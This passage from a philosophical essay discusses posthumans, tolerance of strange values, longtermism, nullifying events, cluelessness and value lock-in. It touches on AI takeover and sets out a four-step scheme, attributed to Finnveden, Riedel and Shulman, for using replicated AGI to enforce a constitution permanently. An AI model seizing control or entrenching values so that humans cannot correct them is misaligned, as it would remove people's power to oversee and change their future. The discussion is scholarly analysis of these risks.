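Roden accepts that some posthumans could be very bad for humans, and considers the objection that we should take precautions. He replies that if we had to avoid every technology with uncertain long-term effects, we could hardly make any decision about technology, including a decision to give one up. A more sensible rule would require some evidence of danger, and he thinks that evidence will appear only when we are about to create posthumans. He gives the example of the nineteenth-century logicians George Boole and Gottlob Frege. Their work later helped make programming languages possible, but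 nobody at the time could have predicted the effect on the world.

We do need evidence, but Roden's conclusion does not follow from that. People want to judge posthumans largely to decide whether to create them, and a judgment made afterwards comes too late for that. By his own definition, posthumans no longer depend on us, so we might be unable to end the experiment if it went badly. Wanting to know the result is also only one interest among many. A doctor may want to know what a new drug does, but that alone would not justify giving it to everyone on Earth.

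Becoming posthuman ourselves would not clearly solve the problem either. If the change altered our values, we would judge the result by our new ones, so our approval would prove as little as our gladness that the Greeks left us alone. To avoid this, we would need judges who understood both human and posthuman life and whom we had some reason to trust beforehand.

Roden's argument works better as a case for small experiments. He accepts that the separation may happen gradually. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit recommended approaching life-changing decisions through reversible steps, as couples do when they live together before marrying. A few volunteers might give up grief for a year, with their memories stored for their return. But small steps can carry people further than they meant to go. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Posthuman Life*, a review of Roden's later book, warns that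 we might not realise we were crossing a bridge until we had reached the other side.

### How much difference to tolerate

We can think other people's values are worse than ours and still leave those people alone. Carlsmith imagines a liberal society that includes some humans who love paperclips. They are kind, honest and law-abiding, and they spend their spare money on boxes of paperclips to stack in their gardens. Most liberals would think the paperclip lovers should be free to do this, just as a neighbour is free to collect stamps or watch bad television. Carlsmith thinks we should treat artificial minds with strange values similarly if they are equally peaceful. He is even open to tolerating and respecting some that may not be conscious, because he doubts that anyone understands consciousness well enough to make everything depend on it.

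He then supposes that the paperclip lovers prosper lawfully until they control most of the future's resources. Everyone else keeps a safe and ample home, but nearly all the galaxies become paperclips. Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste, but very different from a group killing everyone and taking their property. It is more like losing a race to settle empty land than being invaded, so it does not justify the same kind of force. The forgetters would be even easier to tolerate, as long as they let people leave and did not erase anyone else's memories.

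In the discussion of Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), one commenter complained that the paperclip example makes strange values look emptier than they probably would be. Mozart might dislike today's electronic music but still recognise its makers as fellow musicians. We might plausibly see many of our descendants in a similar way, though the comparison would not apply to any who cared only about something like paperclips.

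Another commenter, Wei Dai, thought humans should keep control of resources until they had worked out what was right, since they could still share later. Carlsmith replied that a small group of programmers could use the same argument to keep power from the rest of humanity. Wei Dai answered that the people excluded would not trust the programmers, which would invite conflict, and that small groups have a poor record of solving moral questions alone. These are good reasons to share power among humans, and they may also be reasons to share some with other minds, who could fight if we excluded them and might notice mistakes that all humans make.

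Carlsmith does not tolerate killing, torture or slavery. Parents may not torture their children at home, and he thinks the same should apply to people who could one day make digital minds suffer on a home computer. He accepts that these limits are not neutral and that setting them will probably require some specifically human values. This matters most when the victims do not object. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that much past moral progress came from mistreated groups speaking up for themselves, whereas digital servants designed to enjoy their work would never complain. Carlsmith explicitly rules out owning slaves who suffer, but a ban on owning happy ones could not be justified by the servants' own values.

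## What people now can do for a future unlike their own

Even if everyone alive agreed to ban owning digital servants, including contented ones, their descendants could repeal the ban. It would help those servants only if it, or something it led to, lasted until they existed. Someone can therefore accept that our descendants' values matter a great deal and still think that people now can do little about them. Similarly, the plague approaching Europe in 1347 mattered enormously to the people there, but nobody knew how to stop it.

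### Influence that fades

A reform with a 1 per cent chance of ending each year will last 100 years on average. If the chance is 0.01 per cent, it will last 10,000 years on average, about twice as long as writing has existed.

| Chance of ending each year | Average duration | Still there after 100 years | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 37% | 0.004% | practically none |
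| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A reform also stops making a difference once the same change would have happened without it. A country that bans torture 50 years earlier than it otherwise would have prevents 50 years of torture, even if the ban lasts for ever. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney calls both kinds of ending "nullifying events" and asks how rare they must be for work on the far future to be worthwhile.

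Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on preventing the end of civilisation might raise the chance that humanity survives the next 1,000 years by two in 100 trillion. He reaches this deliberately low figure by supposing that all of humanity, working on nothing else for 1,000 years, could raise the chance by one percentage point, and that $1 million buys two trillionths of that labour.

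If people never leave the solar system, the expected benefit of the research is roughly *p* × *v* / *r*, where *p* is the change in the chance of survival, *v* is the value of civilisation per year, and *r* is the yearly rate of nullifying events. The difference lasts 1/*r* years on average. Tarsney sets *v* at 6 billion years of healthy life. With that value, the research does more good than the health programmes only if nullifying events happen less than once in about 83 million years. If our descendants spread to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, civilisation keeps growing, and the research does more good if these events happen less than once in about 7,400 years.

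These thresholds depend heavily on the low estimate of *p*. If $1 million could raise the chance of survival by one in 10 billion, and civilisation were 100 times as valuable as it is today, the threshold even for people who stayed in the solar system would be at most about one nullifying event every 170 years.

Nobody knows the true rate, and Tarsney shows that this uncertainty strengthens the case for trying to influence the far future. Suppose you are 99 per cent sure that a reform has a 1 per cent chance of ending each year, but give a 1 per cent probability to the chance being one in a million. The reform's average duration is then about 10,000 years, although it has only about a 1 per cent chance of lasting even 1,000. Anyone who goes by averages should take the long run seriously. But Tarsney admits that the case may depend on possibilities with a combined probability of one in a billion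 billion or less, and many people would not base their decisions on such small chances.

He also expects changes in values and institutions to be less durable than survival, because people can more easily undo them, or make them later if an early attempt fails. Efforts to influence what descendants care about would therefore be more prone to their effects fading over time than efforts to ensure that descendants exist.

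Influence can still last in a society that changes constantly. Tarsney imagines a society whose values get one step better or worse at random in each period. If reformers improve its values by one step, they will, on average, be one step better from then on than they would have been. The reformers' influence fades only if something pulls the society back towards where it would have been without them. If Morris is right that the way people get energy shapes their values, there is such a pull, and a reformer who ignores it will have little lasting effect.

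### Effects that nobody can foresee

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought that the effects of an action die away like ripples on a pond. Hilary Greaves disagrees in *Cluelessness*. If you stop to help an old woman across the road, you delay her and yourself by a few seconds, and then everyone whose journeys you both affect. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a tiny delay changes which child they conceive. Everything that child and its descendants do is partly a result of your stopping. These effects grow over the generations, and they are unlikely to cancel out. If 10,000 independent effects of equal size are each as likely to be good as bad, their total, whether good or bad, is on average about 80 times the size of one of them.

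We therefore have almost no idea whether helping the old woman will turn out for the best. Greaves does not think this should trouble us, because for every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping does. The unknown effects therefore do not change which action has the better expected result.

She thinks the difficulty is real when there are substantial but different reasons on each side. Her example is giving money for bednets, which protect children from malaria. Saving children's lives changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments do not mirror each other, so we can't assume they cancel out.

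Attempts to shape a radically different future seem likely to raise this difficulty often. Research on ageing might lead people to care about the year 3000 because they expect to be alive then, but it might also let dictators live forever. Suppose one reasonable way of weighing the evidence gives the research an expected value of +10 compared with doing nothing, and another gives it −5. On one rule that Greaves considers, an action is permissible unless some alternative does better on every reasonable weighing, so people may either fund the research or do nothing. On a stricter rule, an action is permissible only if no alternative does better on any reasonable weighing, so neither choice is permissible. The first rule seems more sensible, but it leaves people without guidance.

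David Thorstad's *The scope of longtermism* argues that the far future should determine fewer of our choices than many longtermists suppose. Riley Harris's *Summary* of the paper lists three reasons: an action's effects may not persist, people may be unable to predict those that do, and they may fail to recognise the best long-run option even when it is open to them. For instance, some wording of a law on artificial minds might still protect them in 5,000 years, but the legislators who could choose it have no way of picking it out from thousands of others. Tarsney makes a similar point, that we mainly lack knowledge, by imagining someone with ordinary powers who knew the chances of every outcome. That person could write a book with instructions for putting civilisation on a good path, and include enough scientific discoveries to get everyone to follow them.

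### Whether anyone has steered before

A sceptic can also argue from history that nobody chose the two largest changes in how people live, the shifts to farming and to industry, so humanity may never have steered its course at all. The people who first planted grain wanted to eat the following year. They did not choose the kings, standing armies and slavery that farming societies commonly ended up with. The engineers who first built steam engines wanted to pump water out of mines.

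This shows that huge changes can happen without a plan, but plans sometimes work too. The British campaigners against the slave trade achieved roughly what they intended, and the result has lasted for two centuries. In 1790 Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, with instructions to lend the money to young tradesmen and pay out the last of it after 200 years. The two funds held several million dollars by 1990. But such cases are rare, and 200 years is short by the standards of this debate.

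People who don't know how to improve the far future can also pay for research into how to do it, or save money for later people to spend, as Greaves and MacAskill (2021) suggest in *The case for strong longtermism*. If $1 million grows by 2 per cent a year, with a 1 per cent chance each year of losing it all, then after 200 years there is a 13 per cent chance of having about $52 million, and the average outcome is $7 million. Saving works only if whoever controls the money by then still wants to use it as the donor hoped.

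### States that last

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that preventing human extinction would change the far future less than it seems, because another civilization could replace us. Many people who doubt that they can improve the far future in other ways think they can do so by preventing extinction, since an extinct species never comes back. But even if no other species took our place on Earth, MacAskill thinks there is about an even chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. If the chance of a successor on Earth is also a half, the chance of some replacement is three-quarters. If the replacements were as good as we are, preventing our extinction would then be worth only a quarter as much as if nothing could replace us.

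An AI takeover would probably leave a thriving civilisation, though not a human one. So anyone who thinks preventing a takeover improves the far future is already predicting that one lasting civilisation would be better than another. MacAskill sees no good reason to allow that prediction but refuse to judge whether it would be better for the United States or China to dominate the world permanently. Someone could object that human civilisations would resemble one another much more than they would resemble an artificial one, but MacAskill replies that human civilisations could still differ greatly in worth.

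He thinks civilisation could settle into a fixed state even though it has been in constant flux so far, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably before it settles in a slot. In his view, values have kept changing largely because rulers die, cannot decide what the next generation will care about, and face rebellions, rivals and new inventions. Technology might remove each of these causes.

| Mechanism | How it could make values last | What it requires |
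|---|---|---|
| Institutions run by AI | Machines enforce a constitution and check their successors against the original | Reliable ways of giving an AI a goal, and enough power to enforce it |
| Very long lives | The same people stay in power | A halt to ageing, or copying minds onto computers |
| Designed descendants | Each generation gives the next its own values | Precise control over what new minds want |
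| Self-modification | People make their own beliefs or preferences unshakeable | Precise control over existing minds, and people with lasting power who choose to use it |
| Technological maturity | No new invention upsets the existing order | Discoveries that matter eventually run out |
| Concentrated power | No rival can force a change | One country, alliance or ruler gets far ahead of the rest |
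| Strong defences | Whoever holds territory can keep it | Defence stays much easier than attack, even with the best technology |

Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made the case for the first mechanism at length in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any mental work that people can. They argue that it would allow institutions to pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. As MacAskill explains it, a dominant power could proceed as follows:

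1. Train an AGI to understand a constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give it control of the army and police, or build every military and police machine to obey the constitution.
3. Store copies of it in many places.
4. Reload the original from time to time, to check that later versions still have the same goal.

The last step would be like judges asking the ghosts of the people who wrote the American constitution what they had meant. Storing several copies makes accidental loss very unlikely. Suppose there are ten copies, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of failing in any year, and engineers replace those that fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all ten in a given year is one in 10³⁰. A war could still destroy them all at once, so the plan also needs a power that no outsider can defeat.

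Giving an AGI the right goal may be harder than preserving that goal. Methods for aligning AIs with what people want are still imperfect, and an AGI that misunderstood the constitution would consistently enforce its mistaken interpretation.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in as an event after which there is much less uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. This is wider than the usual sense of the term, which suggests a society that cannot change. A country's victory could lock in something important even if its government later changed a great deal. The definition also covers rulers who could change their values but almost certainly never will.

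Lock-in could begin before anyone had the means to make it permanent. A world government might secure its power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and use those to secure another 40. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the government has a 10 per cent chance of falling in each stage, and each stage is twice as long as the one before. It has a 35 per cent chance of lasting about 10,000 years and a 12 per cent chance of lasting about 10 million. If the chance of falling also halves with each stage, the government has an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

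Settling space could have a similar effect without any tyranny. Forethought estimates that the Sun's total energy output over minutes or hours would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star in the Milky Way and every galaxy within reach. If settled star systems are easy to defend, whoever arrives first could keep them indefinitely. Auctioning star systems would favour whoever was richest at the time.

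MacAskill thinks events this century will reduce the variance in the future's possible value by about a third. He expects most of that reduction to come from something other than extinction or an AI takeover. These judgments assume that AGI will probably arrive within our lifetimes and set off very rapid technological change. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that transformation will take decades, people will have more time to notice and resist an attempt at lock-in.

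### A reason to act and a danger

If later generations can revise everything they inherit, the values people hold this century are only one influence among many. But if some values are about to become permanent, it matters a great deal which ones do, and a small influence now could do more than a large one later.

But lock-in would also make mistakes permanent. An ancient empire with these techniques might have preserved slavery forever by designing slaves who approved of it. Lewis's fear that one generation would rule all later ones fully applies here. Forethought warns that even without a tyrant, parents who could choose their children's values might end moral progress by ensuring nobody grew up to disagree with them. Long lives could also slow moral progress if people mostly keep the priorities they formed when young, as Inglehart found.

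The people most eager to lock in their values may be the worst people to do it. MacAskill expects would-be world dictators to be more sadistic and narcissistic than average. Past rulers have often tried to destroy rival beliefs. In 1209, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 of them, and their faith had disappeared from Europe by 1350.

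Decent people could be tempted to make their power permanent too. A liberal who leaves the future open risks a fascist victory one day, and a fascist has the same worry about liberals. Each may conclude that it would be reckless to leave their own victory reversible. A rule that nobody may ever take permanent power would protect them both, but the rule itself would have to last a very long time to work.

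### Waiting until people know better

Several philosophers think people now should make it likely that later people will find out what the best future is, rather than settle the question themselves. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposed that humanity first reduce the risk of existential catastrophe and keep it low, then spend as long as necessary working out what kind of future would be best, and only then start creating it. He calls the middle stage the long reflection. Under this proposal, people now would mainly reduce those risks and put off irreversible steps.

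The idea of a long reflection assumes that a society can be stable enough to reflect in safety without becoming so stable that nothing can change. Hanson would see the necessary controls as a step towards the world government he fears. A reflection lasting 1,000 years would also span some 40 generations at the present pace, and values would keep changing throughout, often for reasons unrelated to argument. The people who reached an answer would be distant descendants of those who began, perhaps with values their ancestors would have found horrifying. If people lived long enough to complete the reflection themselves, there would be fewer newcomers to challenge them.

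Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) offers a more general idea. Viatopia is a state of society from which people are on course for a future that is nearly as good as possible, whatever that turns out to be. The long reflection is one form it might take. MacAskill compares viatopia to a good education for a teenager who has not chosen a career, and to high ground for travellers who are lost. He rejects designing a perfect society, because past utopias mostly look dreadful to later readers. He also thinks that solving urgent problems one at a time, which the philosopher Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering, is not enough when many huge problems arrive at once. It does not help people decide whether to speed up AI for the sake of medicine or slow it down for safety.

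MacAskill borrows John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are things people have reason to want whatever else they want. He suggests a provisional list for a whole society, which might include wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He would add to it conditions that help people choose well, such as keeping many futures possible, letting better arguments win over time, and making these arrangements hard to overturn.

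This is sensible advice, but the definition of viatopia makes it hard to know when a society has reached it. A rich, peaceful and well-informed society might still be heading for a terrible future, and people could not tell without some idea of which ways of making decisions lead to good results. The practical steps also need closer study. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) says that the case for improving the future depends on the concrete actions people can take, and describes its own suggestions as potential actions that nobody has examined in depth.

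Carlsmith reaches a similar position in 80,000 Hours' *Joe Carlsmith on navigating serious philosophical confusion*. He distinguishes welfare longtermism, which focuses on how well future people's lives go, from wisdom longtermism, which aims for a wise and capable civilisation. He prefers the second partly because of infinite ethics, the study of how to compare worlds that contain infinitely many people. He thinks it shows that no simple theory of value can be right. He also thinks that people now are only beginning to understand such problems, and that much wiser descendants could deal with them better.

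Wisdom longtermism therefore implies that people now should leave many deep questions alone. When Carlsmith hears a strange argument, he asks whether acting on it now would be better than leaving it to later people, rather than whether it could matter at all. He would still have a few people look for decisions that can't wait. For everyone else, the priorities are familiar ones, such as preventing pandemics and dangerous AI.

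He does not claim this is safe. People might become wiser and then learn that they should have acted differently while they could. He also warns against assuming that a civilisation will be wise merely because it has survived. If there is no moral truth, even much wiser descendants might want things we would reject on reflection.

### Whether keeping options open is neutral

These proposals favour some values over others, even though they leave much undecided. Amish farmers might deny that more wealth and technology are good for every society. Someone who believes that God has already revealed how to live doesn't need a long reflection, and may think that encouraging children to question that revelation harms them. Cohen might object that a society that keeps every future possible treats what it already has as one option among many.

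Waiting also harms particular people. If a treatment for ageing would save 40 million lives a year, delaying it for a decade in order to think would let 400 million people die. That delay is much harder to accept for people who care most about those now alive than for people who want above all to fill the galaxies, since a decade is negligible next to a billion years.

No one can keep every option open. Letting people redesign their children may close off a future in which everyone shares a common nature, but forbidding it closes off other futures, at least for as long as the ban lasts. Hardly anyone wants to preserve the option of creating minds that suffer for ever. People have to decide which options are worth keeping, and that requires some view of what is good.

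Keeping options open is a choice of values. It is more modest than designing a utopia, since people who disagree about the best future can often agree that a world war or a permanent dictatorship would be bad for all of them. It also gives those who turn out to be wrong a chance to find out. But its defenders need to argue for it as a moral position, and they can't expect everyone to accept it as fair just because it leaves open which future is best.

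### What to teach the next generation

The philosopher Tim Mulgan asks which moral code we should teach the next generation, and judges a code by what would happen if we taught it. In *Ethics for Possible Futures* (2014), he considers how the answer changes if the future may be very unlike the present. In a broken future, people can no longer live as the rich world does now. His earlier book, *Ethics for a Broken World* (2011), describes a world without enough to meet everyone's basic needs, where societies must find a fair way to decide who survives. In a virtual future, people spend their whole lives in machines that give them any experience they like. In a digital future, digital beings that feel nothing have replaced humans.

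A moral code can work well in one future and badly in another. Children who learn that everyone has an absolute right to food and medicine may do well in a rich world, but struggle in a broken one where nobody can honour that right. Suppose this code scores 10 in a rich future and −20 in a broken one, while a more flexible code scores 8 and 0. It is then better to teach the flexible code if the chance of a broken future is above about 9 per cent. An unlikely future can therefore affect what we should teach now.

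How people should prepare for a virtual or digital future depends partly on what makes a life good. Parents have no reason to teach children to prefer real friends to simulated ones if pleasure is all that matters. But if contact with reality also matters, children need to learn this before they can move into virtual worlds, because they may never want to leave. They also need some idea of why experience matters before they decide whether to hand the world over to machines that experience nothing.

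Mulgan's approach depends on moral teaching, which may not work. Children often reject what their parents teach, and selection and circumstances may shape their values more than lessons do. But the approach requires much less foresight than planning for the next million years, because parents and teachers need to influence only the next generation, which can then use what it has learned to decide what to teach its own children. Pupils can also argue with their teachers, as Habermas observed, whereas people with engineered values might never want to. The approach would fail if one generation did something that later generations could not undo, so anyone who relies on it still has reason to prevent lock-in.
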